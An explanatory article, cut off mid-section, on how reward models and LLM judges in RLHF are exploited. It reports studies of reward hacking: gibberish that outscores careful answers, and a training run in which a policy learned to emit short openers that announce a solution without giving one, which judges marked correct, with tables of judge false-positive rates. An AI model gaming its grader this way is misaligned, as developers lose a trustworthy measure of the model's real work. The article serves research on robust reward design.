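# Exploits of reward models in RLHF, and how they differ from prompt injection against deployed assistants

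## What does a reward model do in training, and what counts as exploiting it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or a fitting tone. Because a training run produces far more answers than people could read, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer, and they use its scores in place of human judgements. The scores contain errors, so some texts, called exploits, score high without being good answers. Training pushes the language model towards whatever scores high, which can include exploits. Exploits somewhat resemble prompt injection, an attack through the text that a deployed assistant reads, but they arise during training and usually work against the reward model rather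 than the assistant.

### From comparisons to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the basic pipeline into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions by having it imitate good answers. They then collect human preferences between answers and fit a reward model to those preferences. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Current pipelines add many more stages and rounds to this core.

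The classic case is InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained with the help of about 40 contractors, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The contractors wrote demonstrations for the first step, which used some 13,000 prompts. For the second step, which used about 33,000 prompts, they ranked between four and nine answers at a time. Ranking produces many comparisons from a few answers, since four ranked answers yield six pairs and nine yield 36. But pairs from the same prompt are so similar that the reward model overfitted in a single pass when the team shuffled all the pairs together, so the team processed each prompt's pairs as one unit.

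The team built the reward model from a language model with 6 billion parameters. They removed the final layer, which predicts the next word, and trained the rest to output a single number. Most reward models are still built this way. A small added layer converts the model's internal state at the last token (a word or fragment of a word) into a score for the whole answer.

People supplied only comparisons, and getting from comparisons to scores takes a statistical assumption. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which the difference between two scores fixes how often one answer beats the other. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$:

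$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%, since $e^{-2}$ is roughly 0.135 and 1/1.135 is roughly 0.88. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the human's actual choice. This loss is about 0.13 if the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 points above the other, and about 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below, in which case training adjusts the model much more strongly.

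The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. As Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, this objective constrains relative scores but not absolute ones. A score of 5 therefore means little by itself. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point themselves, by shifting the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

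In the InstructGPT project, contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. In a cross-validation test, reward models predicted the choices of the contractors behind their training data 72.4% of the time, and the choices of other contractors 69.6% of the time. That is close to the highest accuracy that human disagreement allows. It was also accurate enough to be useful, since raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has over a hundred times as many. But the reward models' accuracy figures are averages over the answers that models of the day ordinarily wrote, and more than a quarter of the predictions were wrong even for those answers.

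### Training the policy on the score

In the third step the policy receives a prompt from a dataset, writes an answer, and gets a score. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and the first term is its average score. The second term is the KL penalty. It measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference model, usually the instruction-following model from the first step, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. For a single answer the penalty comes to $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much likelier the policy has made that answer. With $\beta$ at 0.05, say, an answer that the policy produces 22,000 times as readily as the reference model (a log ratio of about 10) loses half a point of reward.

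Ouyang and colleagues added the KL penalty to limit overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising after real quality has stopped improving. The penalty is large for text that the reference model would almost never write, but it doesn't measure quality. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out that very small, well-targeted changes to a policy could substantially alter its behaviour while adding little KL divergence. An exploit that reads like ordinary prose may therefore incur only a small penalty.

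The objective fixes what to maximise, and a separate algorithm decides how to change the policy. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a further model to estimate how much reward to expect, so that each answer counts as better or worse than expected. That further model is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper scheme, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has since become common in training models to reason. The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, and the group's own average serves as the expectation. The advantage of answer $i$ is

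$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes every token of an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. Suppose four answers score 1, 2, 2 and 7. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is about 2.35, so the advantages are −0.85, −0.43, −0.43 and +1.71. Training reinforces only the last answer, whether its 7 reflects merit or a mistake by the reward model. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a variant of the algorithm, observes that how informative the advantage estimate is depends on the size of the group and the spread of its rewards.

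Larger groups and pass-or-fail rewards strengthen the effect. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 answers. If all 64 answers to a hard question are wrong but the grader passes one by accident, that answer's advantage is about +7.9, while each of the others gets about −0.13. Without that mistake, all the rewards would have been equal and the policy would have learned nothing from the group. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) say more generally that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including errors.

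*DeepSeekMath* kept the KL penalty but moved it from the reward to the training loss. Other methods omit it, including *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematics and relies on a rule-based check of the answers. Results from different training set-ups may therefore differ in whether a KL penalty restrained the model.

### The graders now in use

Scalar reward models are one of several kinds of grader that developers now use as a source of reward. "Grader" here means any system that scores or judges an answer, including human raters.

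| Grader | What it works from | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | The prompt and the answer | One number for the whole answer |
| Process reward model | The prompt and a chain of reasoning | A score for each step |
| Judge | Grading instructions, the prompt, one or more answers | A verdict or score, usually in text |
| Verifier | The answer and a reference answer or test | Usually pass or fail |
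| Rubric | A list of criteria, which a judge marks as met or unmet | A total across the criteria |

A process reward model typically learns from labels that mark each step of a solution as correct, neutral or incorrect. Its step-by-step scores can show where a solution went wrong, unlike a single score at the end.

Judges are language models, and developers either prompt a general one or train one for the purpose. To guard against bias, the prompt for MT-Bench, a well-known chat evaluation, includes instructions to disregard the length of the answers, their order and the names of the assistants.

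A verifier can be a program that compares a final answer with an answer key, or a test suite that runs the policy's code. Some verifiers are language models that compare an answer with a reference, and are therefore judges as well.

Rubrics extend checking to questions that have no answer key. Lambert gives the example of a request for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibit. Anyone could check the first criterion in its rubric, that the response includes exactly five artefacts. A later criterion is that the response conveys intrigue and mystery. Rubrics often give each criterion a weight, sometimes a negative one for common mistakes.

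Strictly speaking, RLHF covers only reward models fitted to human comparisons. When an AI system labels the comparisons instead, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. AI labels are attractive because they are cheaper. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and an AI one under a cent. When a verifier supplies the reward, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Researchers developed rubrics to try to extend RLVR to fields without clear right answers.

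Much of the recent evidence on exploits concerns judges and verifiers, but there is a good case that it also bears on RLHF proper. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that under all three methods the policy trains against a simplified stand-in for what developers want, and that this simplification causes the instability, whatever the source of the reward. Scalar reward models and judges are also both built on language models. Developers sometimes combine graders in a single run, too. The last stage of training for DeepSeek-R1, a prominent reasoning model, mixed verifiable rewards on reasoning problems with preference reward models.

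The mechanisms probably carry over from verifiers to reward models better than the numbers do. A verifier has a false-positive rate, the share of wrong or empty answers that it accepts as correct. A scalar reward model only assigns scores, so it has no such rate until somebody picks a threshold, and Bradley–Terry training doesn't set a zero point that could serve as one. A verifier's 30% false-positive rate therefore doesn't translate into any particular fact about a reward model.

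### What counts as an exploit

Wang and colleagues write $r^{*}(x,y)$ for the true objective, $\tilde r(x,y)$ for the score that stands in for it, and call the difference the proxy gap:

$$\Delta(x,y) = r^{*}(x,y) - \tilde r(x,y)$$

An exploit is a text that gets a high score from a grader without the quality that the score is meant to measure. Graders also err in the other direction. A checker that compares strings may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2", which denies reward to a good answer but doesn't reward a bad one. Gupta and Joshi also distinguish random errors from systematic ones, which depend on some property of the text, such as its format or a keyword. A policy can learn to reproduce such a property, so it can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones.

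"Exploit" refers to the text, while "reward hacking" refers to a policy learning to raise its reward by means other than doing the task as intended. An exploit can exist without reward hacking, since a researcher may construct one that no policy ever finds.

Some definitions are narrower. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats reward hacking as a synonym for overoptimisation, which it defines as a regime in which raising the proxy's score strictly lowers true reward. A policy that gains score by padding its answers while quality stays level would not meet this definition, though it meets the broader one. The broader definition suits a catalogue of texts better, because a single text can have a gap between its score and its quality but can't show whether quality falls as the score rises.

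Developers decide what counts as true quality. A lucky guess that follows nonsensical reasoning is a success if they want correct final answers, but Gupta and Joshi note that it is a false positive if they want valid reasoning, even when the checker has compared the final answer perfectly.

### Measuring the gap with a gold grader

Experimenters can't measure $r^{*}$ directly, so they substitute the scores of a gold grader, which is a more trusted grader kept out of the policy's training. Gao and colleagues built the best-known version. Collecting enough human labels for their measurements would have cost too much, so they used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the gold grader and treated its scores as true quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. The team then trained proxy reward models with between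 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels, holding back a tenth of the pairs for testing.

The team then optimised against each proxy with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, tracking both scores. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged, has it write $n$ answers, and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Since the scores have no natural zero, the researchers shifted them so that the starting policy averaged zero on every grader. They took the gap between the proxy and gold scores as a sign of how far the optimisation had exploited the proxy. The gold score at first rose with the proxy score, but later fell.

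The same experiments also tested the KL penalty. At a given distance from the starting policy, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably raise the gold score. Its effect resembled stopping training early. The researchers caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

In this experiment, the gold grader is a learned model with its own errors, and it shares an architecture with the proxies, so they may make the same mistakes. If both overrate a text by the same amount, comparing their scores won't reveal the error. The method therefore measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model, but not how far the gold model departs from human judgment.

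A similar worry applies to human raters. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to language models, calls it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same raters whose labels trained it, because training gives the model an incentive to exploit quirks of the labelling. Ouyang and colleagues partly addressed this by hiring a second group of contractors who had labelled none of the training data. This group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the first, so quirks of individual raters are unlikely to explain the preference. The result is weaker evidence against habits common to such contractors, since both groups came from the same vendors.

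Some texts can be judged without a gold grader. An empty answer doesn't solve a math problem, so any judge that passes it has made a mistake. Gupta and Joshi cite work in which language-model judges approved a response consisting of a single punctuation mark.

### The word "prompt"

A reward model scores the user's prompt and the answer together. A judge's input also includes the developer's grading instructions, which surround the user's prompt and the answer. People who work with judges call these instructions a prompt too. During ordinary RLHF, the policy controls only the answer, because the user prompts come from a dataset and the instructions come from the developer. Most known exploits are therefore in the answer. Wang and colleagues list padding, an authoritative tone and attractive formatting among the common ones.

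In a prompt injection, someone places text in a model's input so that the model follows it as an instruction against the wishes of its user or operator. In a jailbreak, a user writes a prompt that gets a model to break its safety rules. An exploit of a scalar reward model need not contain an instruction, and the policy can learn the exploit through training alone, without anyone intending an attack.

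## Why do reward models give high scores to worthless text?

Reward models overrate some worthless texts because human comparisons check their scores on very few texts, and because the models learn to reward features that merely accompany quality. The harm from these errors depends on how hard training optimises for the score and how large the worst errors are.

### Texts outside the preference data

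Preference data cover a tiny fraction of the texts that a policy could write. The InstructGPT contractors ranked fewer than 300,000 answers, but with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{450}$ possible answers of 100 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish that no one has ranked, yet a reward model gives every one a score. Some gibberish and near-empty answers get high scores.

A neural network scores unfamiliar text by generalising from its training examples, but many ways of generalising fit the same comparisons about equally well. Researchers call this problem underspecification. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much it matters in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained a language model five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. For each of three tasks, two in summarisation and one in dialogue,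 they then fine-tuned each copy into a reward model five times, again changing only the seed. This gave 25 reward models of each size per task.

On held-out data resembling the training data, the 25 models were about equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time, both in dialogue and in one of the summarisation tasks. Some of these differences were presumably harmless because the answers were about equally good. However, reward models from other pretraining runs also scored a model's picks significantly lower than the model itself did, which suggests that errors specific to that model had helped those picks get selected. Reinforcement learning against one reward model widened the disagreement.

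There is also some direct evidence that exploits tend to lie far from ordinary answers. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 flag reward-hacked answers and examined where these fell in a reward model's internal representation. Across four language models and 15 datasets, the flagged answers were pronounced outliers relative to the starting policy's answers, while normal answers from the trained policies were not. They designed the reward model themselves, so the separation may be less clean in standard ones.

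### Cues that accompany quality

Comparing reward models can't reveal errors that they all share, and Eisenstein and colleagues also found errors of this kind. In one case, every reward model in a group gave a positive score to a long-winded reply that didn't answer the user.

Such shared errors probably come from the preference data. If longer answers tend to be more informative, people will choose them more often, and a reward model can predict many choices from length alone. Suppose the longer answer wins 60% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that uses only length fits the data best when it scores the longer answer $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ higher. The comparisons may not separate the effect of length from the effect of information, in which case a policy can raise its score by padding its answers.

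A cue can also predict quality within the training data but not beyond it. Gao and colleagues give the example of length that indicates quality up to a point, after which extra length adds nothing. They had seen optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

Process reward models have a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues cite work in which these models scored longer reasoning steps higher even though the logic was the same. They also argue that a confident, invented explanation can outscore an admission of uncertainty if the grader rewards whatever looks logical.

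People like some of these features too, so a grader's preference for them isn't always an error. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares graders with people on pairs of answers that differ in a chosen feature. Reward models differed most from people on jargon and vagueness, where miscalibration was above 50%, and least on structured formatting, where it was about 15%. Judges preferred sycophantic answers roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The samples were small (100 queries for jargon, structure and length), but the results suggest that a high score for a vague answer is more likely to be a mistake than a high score for a structured one.

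### Answers to a different question

Both answers in a training comparison respond to the same prompt, so a reward model can often pick the better one by its style and coherence, without checking it against the question. *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests for this with a benchmark called Contrast Instructions. In one example, the first prompt asks what RAM stands for and the second asks about ROM. "Random Access Memory" is right only for the first, so a reward model should score it higher there. The cases come from four datasets and pair prompts that have similar wording but different correct answers.

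Researchers tested reward models built on LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023. Given one prompt and two answers, the reward models scored the matching answer higher 53.6% of the time. Given one answer and two prompts, they scored the matching prompt higher 49.4% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Three of the researchers also judged 100 examples, and their majority vote was right about 82% of the time on both tests. Changes to training and scoring raised the models' results only to 57.3% and 54.1%.

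The benchmark deliberately uses near-identical prompts, so these results don't show that the reward models ignored prompts altogether. Still, later models seem to have a similar tendency. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports that deleting the question generally changed a solution's score less than deleting parts of the solution. Some of that may be harmless, because a worked solution often reveals the question.

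A prompt can also shift the scores of its answers regardless of their quality, and reward model training doesn't correct this because it never compares answers to different prompts. *Poolwise* (2026) found that all 17 released reward models it examined gave lower average scores to answers to longer prompts, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations, while human helpfulness ratings barely differed. A shift that is the same for every answer to a prompt would cancel out within a GRPO group.

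### What optimisation does to the errors

The 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues remain the standard measurement of how optimisation affects real quality. They describe how the gold grader's score changes as the policy moves away from its starting point. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The gold score $R$ followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

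where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets the initial gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly it erodes. Under best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it started at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. Choosing among 1,000 answers gives a divergence of about 5.9 and a $d$ of about 2.4, while choosing among 60,000 gives about 10.0 and 3.2. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and the formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach its peak, so the same divergence can correspond to very different amounts of optimisation.

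Why does the gold score fall, and not just level off? Gao and colleagues consider a grader whose score is quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed. On average, the share of any extra score that comes from quality is then

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

This share is always positive, so quality would rise more slowly than the score but never fall. They mostly attribute the fall to answers moving outside the reward model's training data, where score and quality are less closely linked.

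*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic curve, although the "gold" measure was GPT-4's verdicts. According to work that Wang and colleagues review, retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less.

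Some runs never reach the point where gold ratings decline. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained creative-writing policies against judges. When they weakened the term that keeps the policy near its starting point, gold ratings generally improved over the range they tested.

The main revision concerns the amount of preference data, for which Gao and colleagues found no clean formula. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* derives one from a simplified model in which answer quality is normally distributed. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the achievable gain in quality grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\ln M, K)}$. Once $K$ exceeds about $\ln M$, moving further from the starting policy brings no more gain and risks overoptimisation. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gold score closely followed $\sqrt{\ln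 M}$, though $\ln M$ fitted about as well for the smallest proxies. Those experiments reranked or reweighted sampled answers, so the formula still needs testing on policies trained with reinforcement learning.

### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

The harm from optimisation also depends on how common very large errors are. Errors are heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed.

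Here is a constructed example. Suppose the quality of a policy's answers follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Two graders each give a score equal to quality plus an error that is independent of quality:

- The light-tailed grader makes a normal error, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, on every answer.
- The heavy-tailed grader scores 99 answers in 100 exactly right and overrates the hundredth by at least 10 points. The chance that such an error exceeds $x$ is $(10/x)^2$, so a quarter of them exceed 20 and one in a hundred exceeds 100.

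With best-of-n sampling, the expected quality of the chosen answer is approximately:

| Answers sampled | Light-tailed grader | Heavy-tailed grader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.08 |

With the light-tailed grader, quality makes up half of the winning score on average, and the winner's quality keeps rising as the number of answers grows. The heavy-tailed grader does better with ten answers, because about 90% of the time none of them is overrated. Among a thousand answers, several are almost certainly overrated, and the winner is usually the one with the largest error. Its quality is close to average even though its score is typically near 38.

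The heavy-tailed grader also does much better on the usual test of accuracy, ranking random pairs of answers correctly about 99% of the time, compared with 75% for the light-tailed grader. But this test is a poor measure of how accurately a grader scores the rare answers that come out on top when there are many to choose from.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.) The proofs assume that the error is independent of quality, and they consider answers that score above a threshold as that threshold rises. If the error has a much heavier tail than quality, the expected quality of these answers falls back to the average. If the error is sufficiently light-tailed and quality has no upper limit, their expected quality rises without limit.

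"Catastrophic Goodhart" also proves that a KL penalty can't rule out this failure when scores are heavy-tailed. A policy can write ordinary answers nearly all the time and occasionally write an enormously overrated one. Suppose the starting policy's chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^2$. Raising the chance of scores above 100 from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 adds about 2 points to the average score, at a KL divergence of about 0.036. Raising the chance of scores above 1,000 from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 also adds about 2 points, but at a divergence of only about 0.006. As the threshold rises, the divergence needed for the same gain falls towards zero. With light-tailed scores, a small divergence permits only a small gain. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training would find them.

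Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores of real reward models are heavy-tailed, using two open models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored random token sequences with both models, and text from a chat model with the larger one. The scores looked approximately normal, except that the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched directly for high-scoring sequences. The best one they found was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 but gain less than 0.03 points in average score. This is decent evidence against extreme tails in those two models, but sampling and one search method cover very little of the space of possible texts.

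Light tails also don't guarantee safety, because real reward models' errors probably depend on the quality of the answer. Kwa and colleagues describe a grader that scores very good and very bad answers exactly but makes large, normally distributed errors on middling ones. The highest scores then go almost entirely to middling answers with errors that happen to raise their scores, so further optimisation stops finding better answers. They think a dependence of this kind explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall even though reward models appear to be light-tailed.

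El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the tail of the error determines whether optimisation is useless or harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption of independence and shows that a heavy-tailed error can then make optimisation harmful where an independent error would only make it useless.

### Would a larger or more accurate grader be enough?

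There is good evidence that larger reward models help. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, $\beta$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, so quality eroded more slowly. They also found weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their size and amount of training data. If that held generally, developers could rely on improving held-out accuracy. A larger policy didn't seem to undo the benefit, since policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence.

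Raychev and colleagues found that larger judges also gave better results. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against judges of different sizes and used a 32-billion-parameter gold judge to rate its stories. The ratings were Elo scores, which summarise wins and losses in pairwise contests. When the training judge gave a verdict without writing out any reasoning, the policy's five best snapshots averaged 1467 with a judge of 4 billion parameters, 1513 with 8 billion and 1630 with 14 billion. Increasing the judge's size therefore still helped when the judge was already twice as large as the policy.

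Larger reward models reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Eisenstein and colleagues found that even at larger sizes, a reward model scored its own picks differently from how other models scored them. More data also helps slowly. Increasing the number of comparisons $M$ 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only about 40%.

A more accurate judge can train a worse policy. Raychev and colleagues also trained judges that reason before giving a verdict. At every size tested, these agreed with the gold judge on a fixed set of human-written stories more often than judges without reasoning did. But the judges without reasoning produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. Within one reasoning judge's training run, a checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy also trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%. Larger policies peaked earlier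 against the reasoning judges, after about 130 training steps for 8 billion parameters and 320 for 4 billion. This differs from what Gao and colleagues found, and may mean that stronger policies find a judge's weaknesses sooner.

The comparison between the two kinds of judge is less secure than the seven-to-one score suggests. Like the judges that came out ahead, the gold judge doesn't reason, and it belongs to the same model family as the others, so it may share the winners' preferences. When a different judge compared 80 pairs of stories, it preferred those from the non-reasoning judges' policies in only 42. Policies with high gold ratings could also be conspicuously repetitive. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy's best-rated snapshot began with the same line.

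## Which exploits have researchers found by looking for them?

Researchers look for exploits by holding a grader fixed and giving it texts that deserve a low score. Some write these texts by hand, and others have a program search for them. Their finds fall roughly into three classes:

- text outside ordinary language, such as strings of unrelated word fragments, which any reader would recognise as gibberish
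- empty or formulaic answers, such as a punctuation mark, or a phrase that announces a solution and stops there
- fluent answers with surface appeal, which respond to the question but owe part of their score to length, formatting or tone

The strongest evidence on gibberish comes from studies of scalar reward models, while most of the evidence on empty answers comes from studies of judges that compare an answer with a reference. So it is hard to say which class of exploit is most dangerous to any one grader.

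### Text outside ordinary language

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found meaningless text that reward models score above careful answers from GPT-5. They trained a language model to get higher scores from the reward model under attack, and scrambled its output before scoring so that the search could reach text nobody would write. Their search needed only the reward model's scores, not access to its internals. Adv-RM, an earlier automated search, had stayed within readable language.

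The team targeted two 8-billion-parameter reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one built on Llama and the other on Qwen. The Llama version ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. For each of 100 prompts, ranging from factual questions to creative writing, the team compared eight gibberish texts with one GPT-5 answer. They tried two ways of scrambling.

| Text | Llama-based model: mean score | Share beating GPT-5 | Qwen-based model: mean score | Share beating GPT-5 |
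|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | 17.5 | – | 8.1 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% | −7.9 | 1.0% |
| Gibberish, first scrambling | 33.6 | 97.6% | 16.9 | 97.9% |
| Gibberish, second scrambling | 43.8 | 100% | 14.8 | 92.9% |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the largest of these gaps, about 26 points, would mean that people are almost certain to prefer the gibberish. Of the 57 texts from the second scrambling that failed to beat GPT-5 on the Qwen-based model, 48 belonged to six prompts.

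Random tokens, used as a control, scored far below the GPT-5 answers, which suggests that reward models don't simply overrate anything unfamiliar. Scrambled output from the language model before its training did even worse on the Llama-based model, averaging about −18, with roughly 1% of texts beating GPT-5. The high scores therefore come from particular patterns that the search had to find. This means the roughly normal scores that Kwa and colleagues found for random sequences don't rule out rare texts that score enormously higher.

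Length also mattered in the one setting where the team tested it. They cut off gibberish from the first scrambling at various points and scored the remaining pieces with the Llama-based model. The shortest pieces scored below zero, and pieces of 1,792 tokens averaged only about 7. Adding the last 256 tokens raised the average above 30. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the extreme score appears only when a long enough stretch of the text is present. But cutting a text short also changes how it ends, and most reward models compute their score at the final token, so the ending may matter as much as the length. The result also doesn't show that short gibberish can't score highly, since the search optimized the scores of complete texts rather than their opening pieces.

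In ordinary RLHF, a KL penalty would discourage a policy from writing such text. If the policy made each of 2,048 tokens only 2.7 times as likely as the reference model does (a log ratio of 1 per token), the penalty with $\beta$ at 0.05 would be about 102 points, far more than the 26 points that the gibberish gains over a GPT-5 answer. Real gibberish would probably need a much larger change in token probabilities. Runs without a KL penalty lack this protection.

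### Empty and formulaic answers

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an exploit that the researchers discovered when a training run failed. They were training a policy on questions with reference answers, using the open model Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. It had stopped solving problems and was writing a handful of short phrases that announced a solution without giving one, which the judge kept marking correct.

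The team then tried ten near-empty texts on a range of judges. Four of the texts were blanks or punctuation marks, and six were openers, three of them in languages other than English. Each judge saw a question, its reference answer and one of the texts, and had to reply yes or no. The prompt for general-purpose models told them to reply no if the solution was unclear or incomplete. The questions came from five test sets covering general reasoning and mathematics from grade school to competition level.

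| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one text on one test set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% |

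Omni-Judge, General-Verifier and Multi-sub RM were trained specifically to check answers. They did better than most general models on average, but the average can be misleading because a policy needs only one text that gets accepted. General-Verifier rejected most of the ten texts nearly every time, yet it accepted one opener on 87% of competition problems. A policy would get more reward on those problems by repeating that opener than by trying to solve them, unless it could solve more than 87%.

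The rates also varied by question set, and the pattern differed between judges. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted under 1% of the near-empty texts on one general-knowledge set but 28% on competition mathematics. GPT-4o accepted about 22% on grade-school arithmetic and under 4% on competition mathematics.

The judges' accuracy on normal answers gave little indication of these failures. The team had the judges grade 500 such answers and compared the verdicts with their own, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.88, close to GPT-4o's 0.90, even though it accepted two-thirds of the near-empty texts.

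Larger judges weren't reliably safer. In the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, had the lowest false-positive rate, but its verdicts on normal answers barely agreed with people's, so it was hardly usable as a judge. The false-positive rate rose sharply at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 to 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

Having the judges reason first, and taking a majority vote over five attempts, lowered the average rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%. Removing the question from the judge's prompt helped much more. For Qwen2.5-72B, the rate fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder school mathematics, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions. Removing the question may help because a judge that sees it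 works out the answer itself, finds that it matches the reference, and replies yes without checking whether the policy gave an answer.

### Rule-based, generative and discriminative verifiers

Rule-based programs are one alternative to judges that accept empty answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared such programs with two kinds of language-model verifier for mathematics: generative verifiers, which write out some reasoning before their verdict, and discriminative verifiers, which give the verdict directly.

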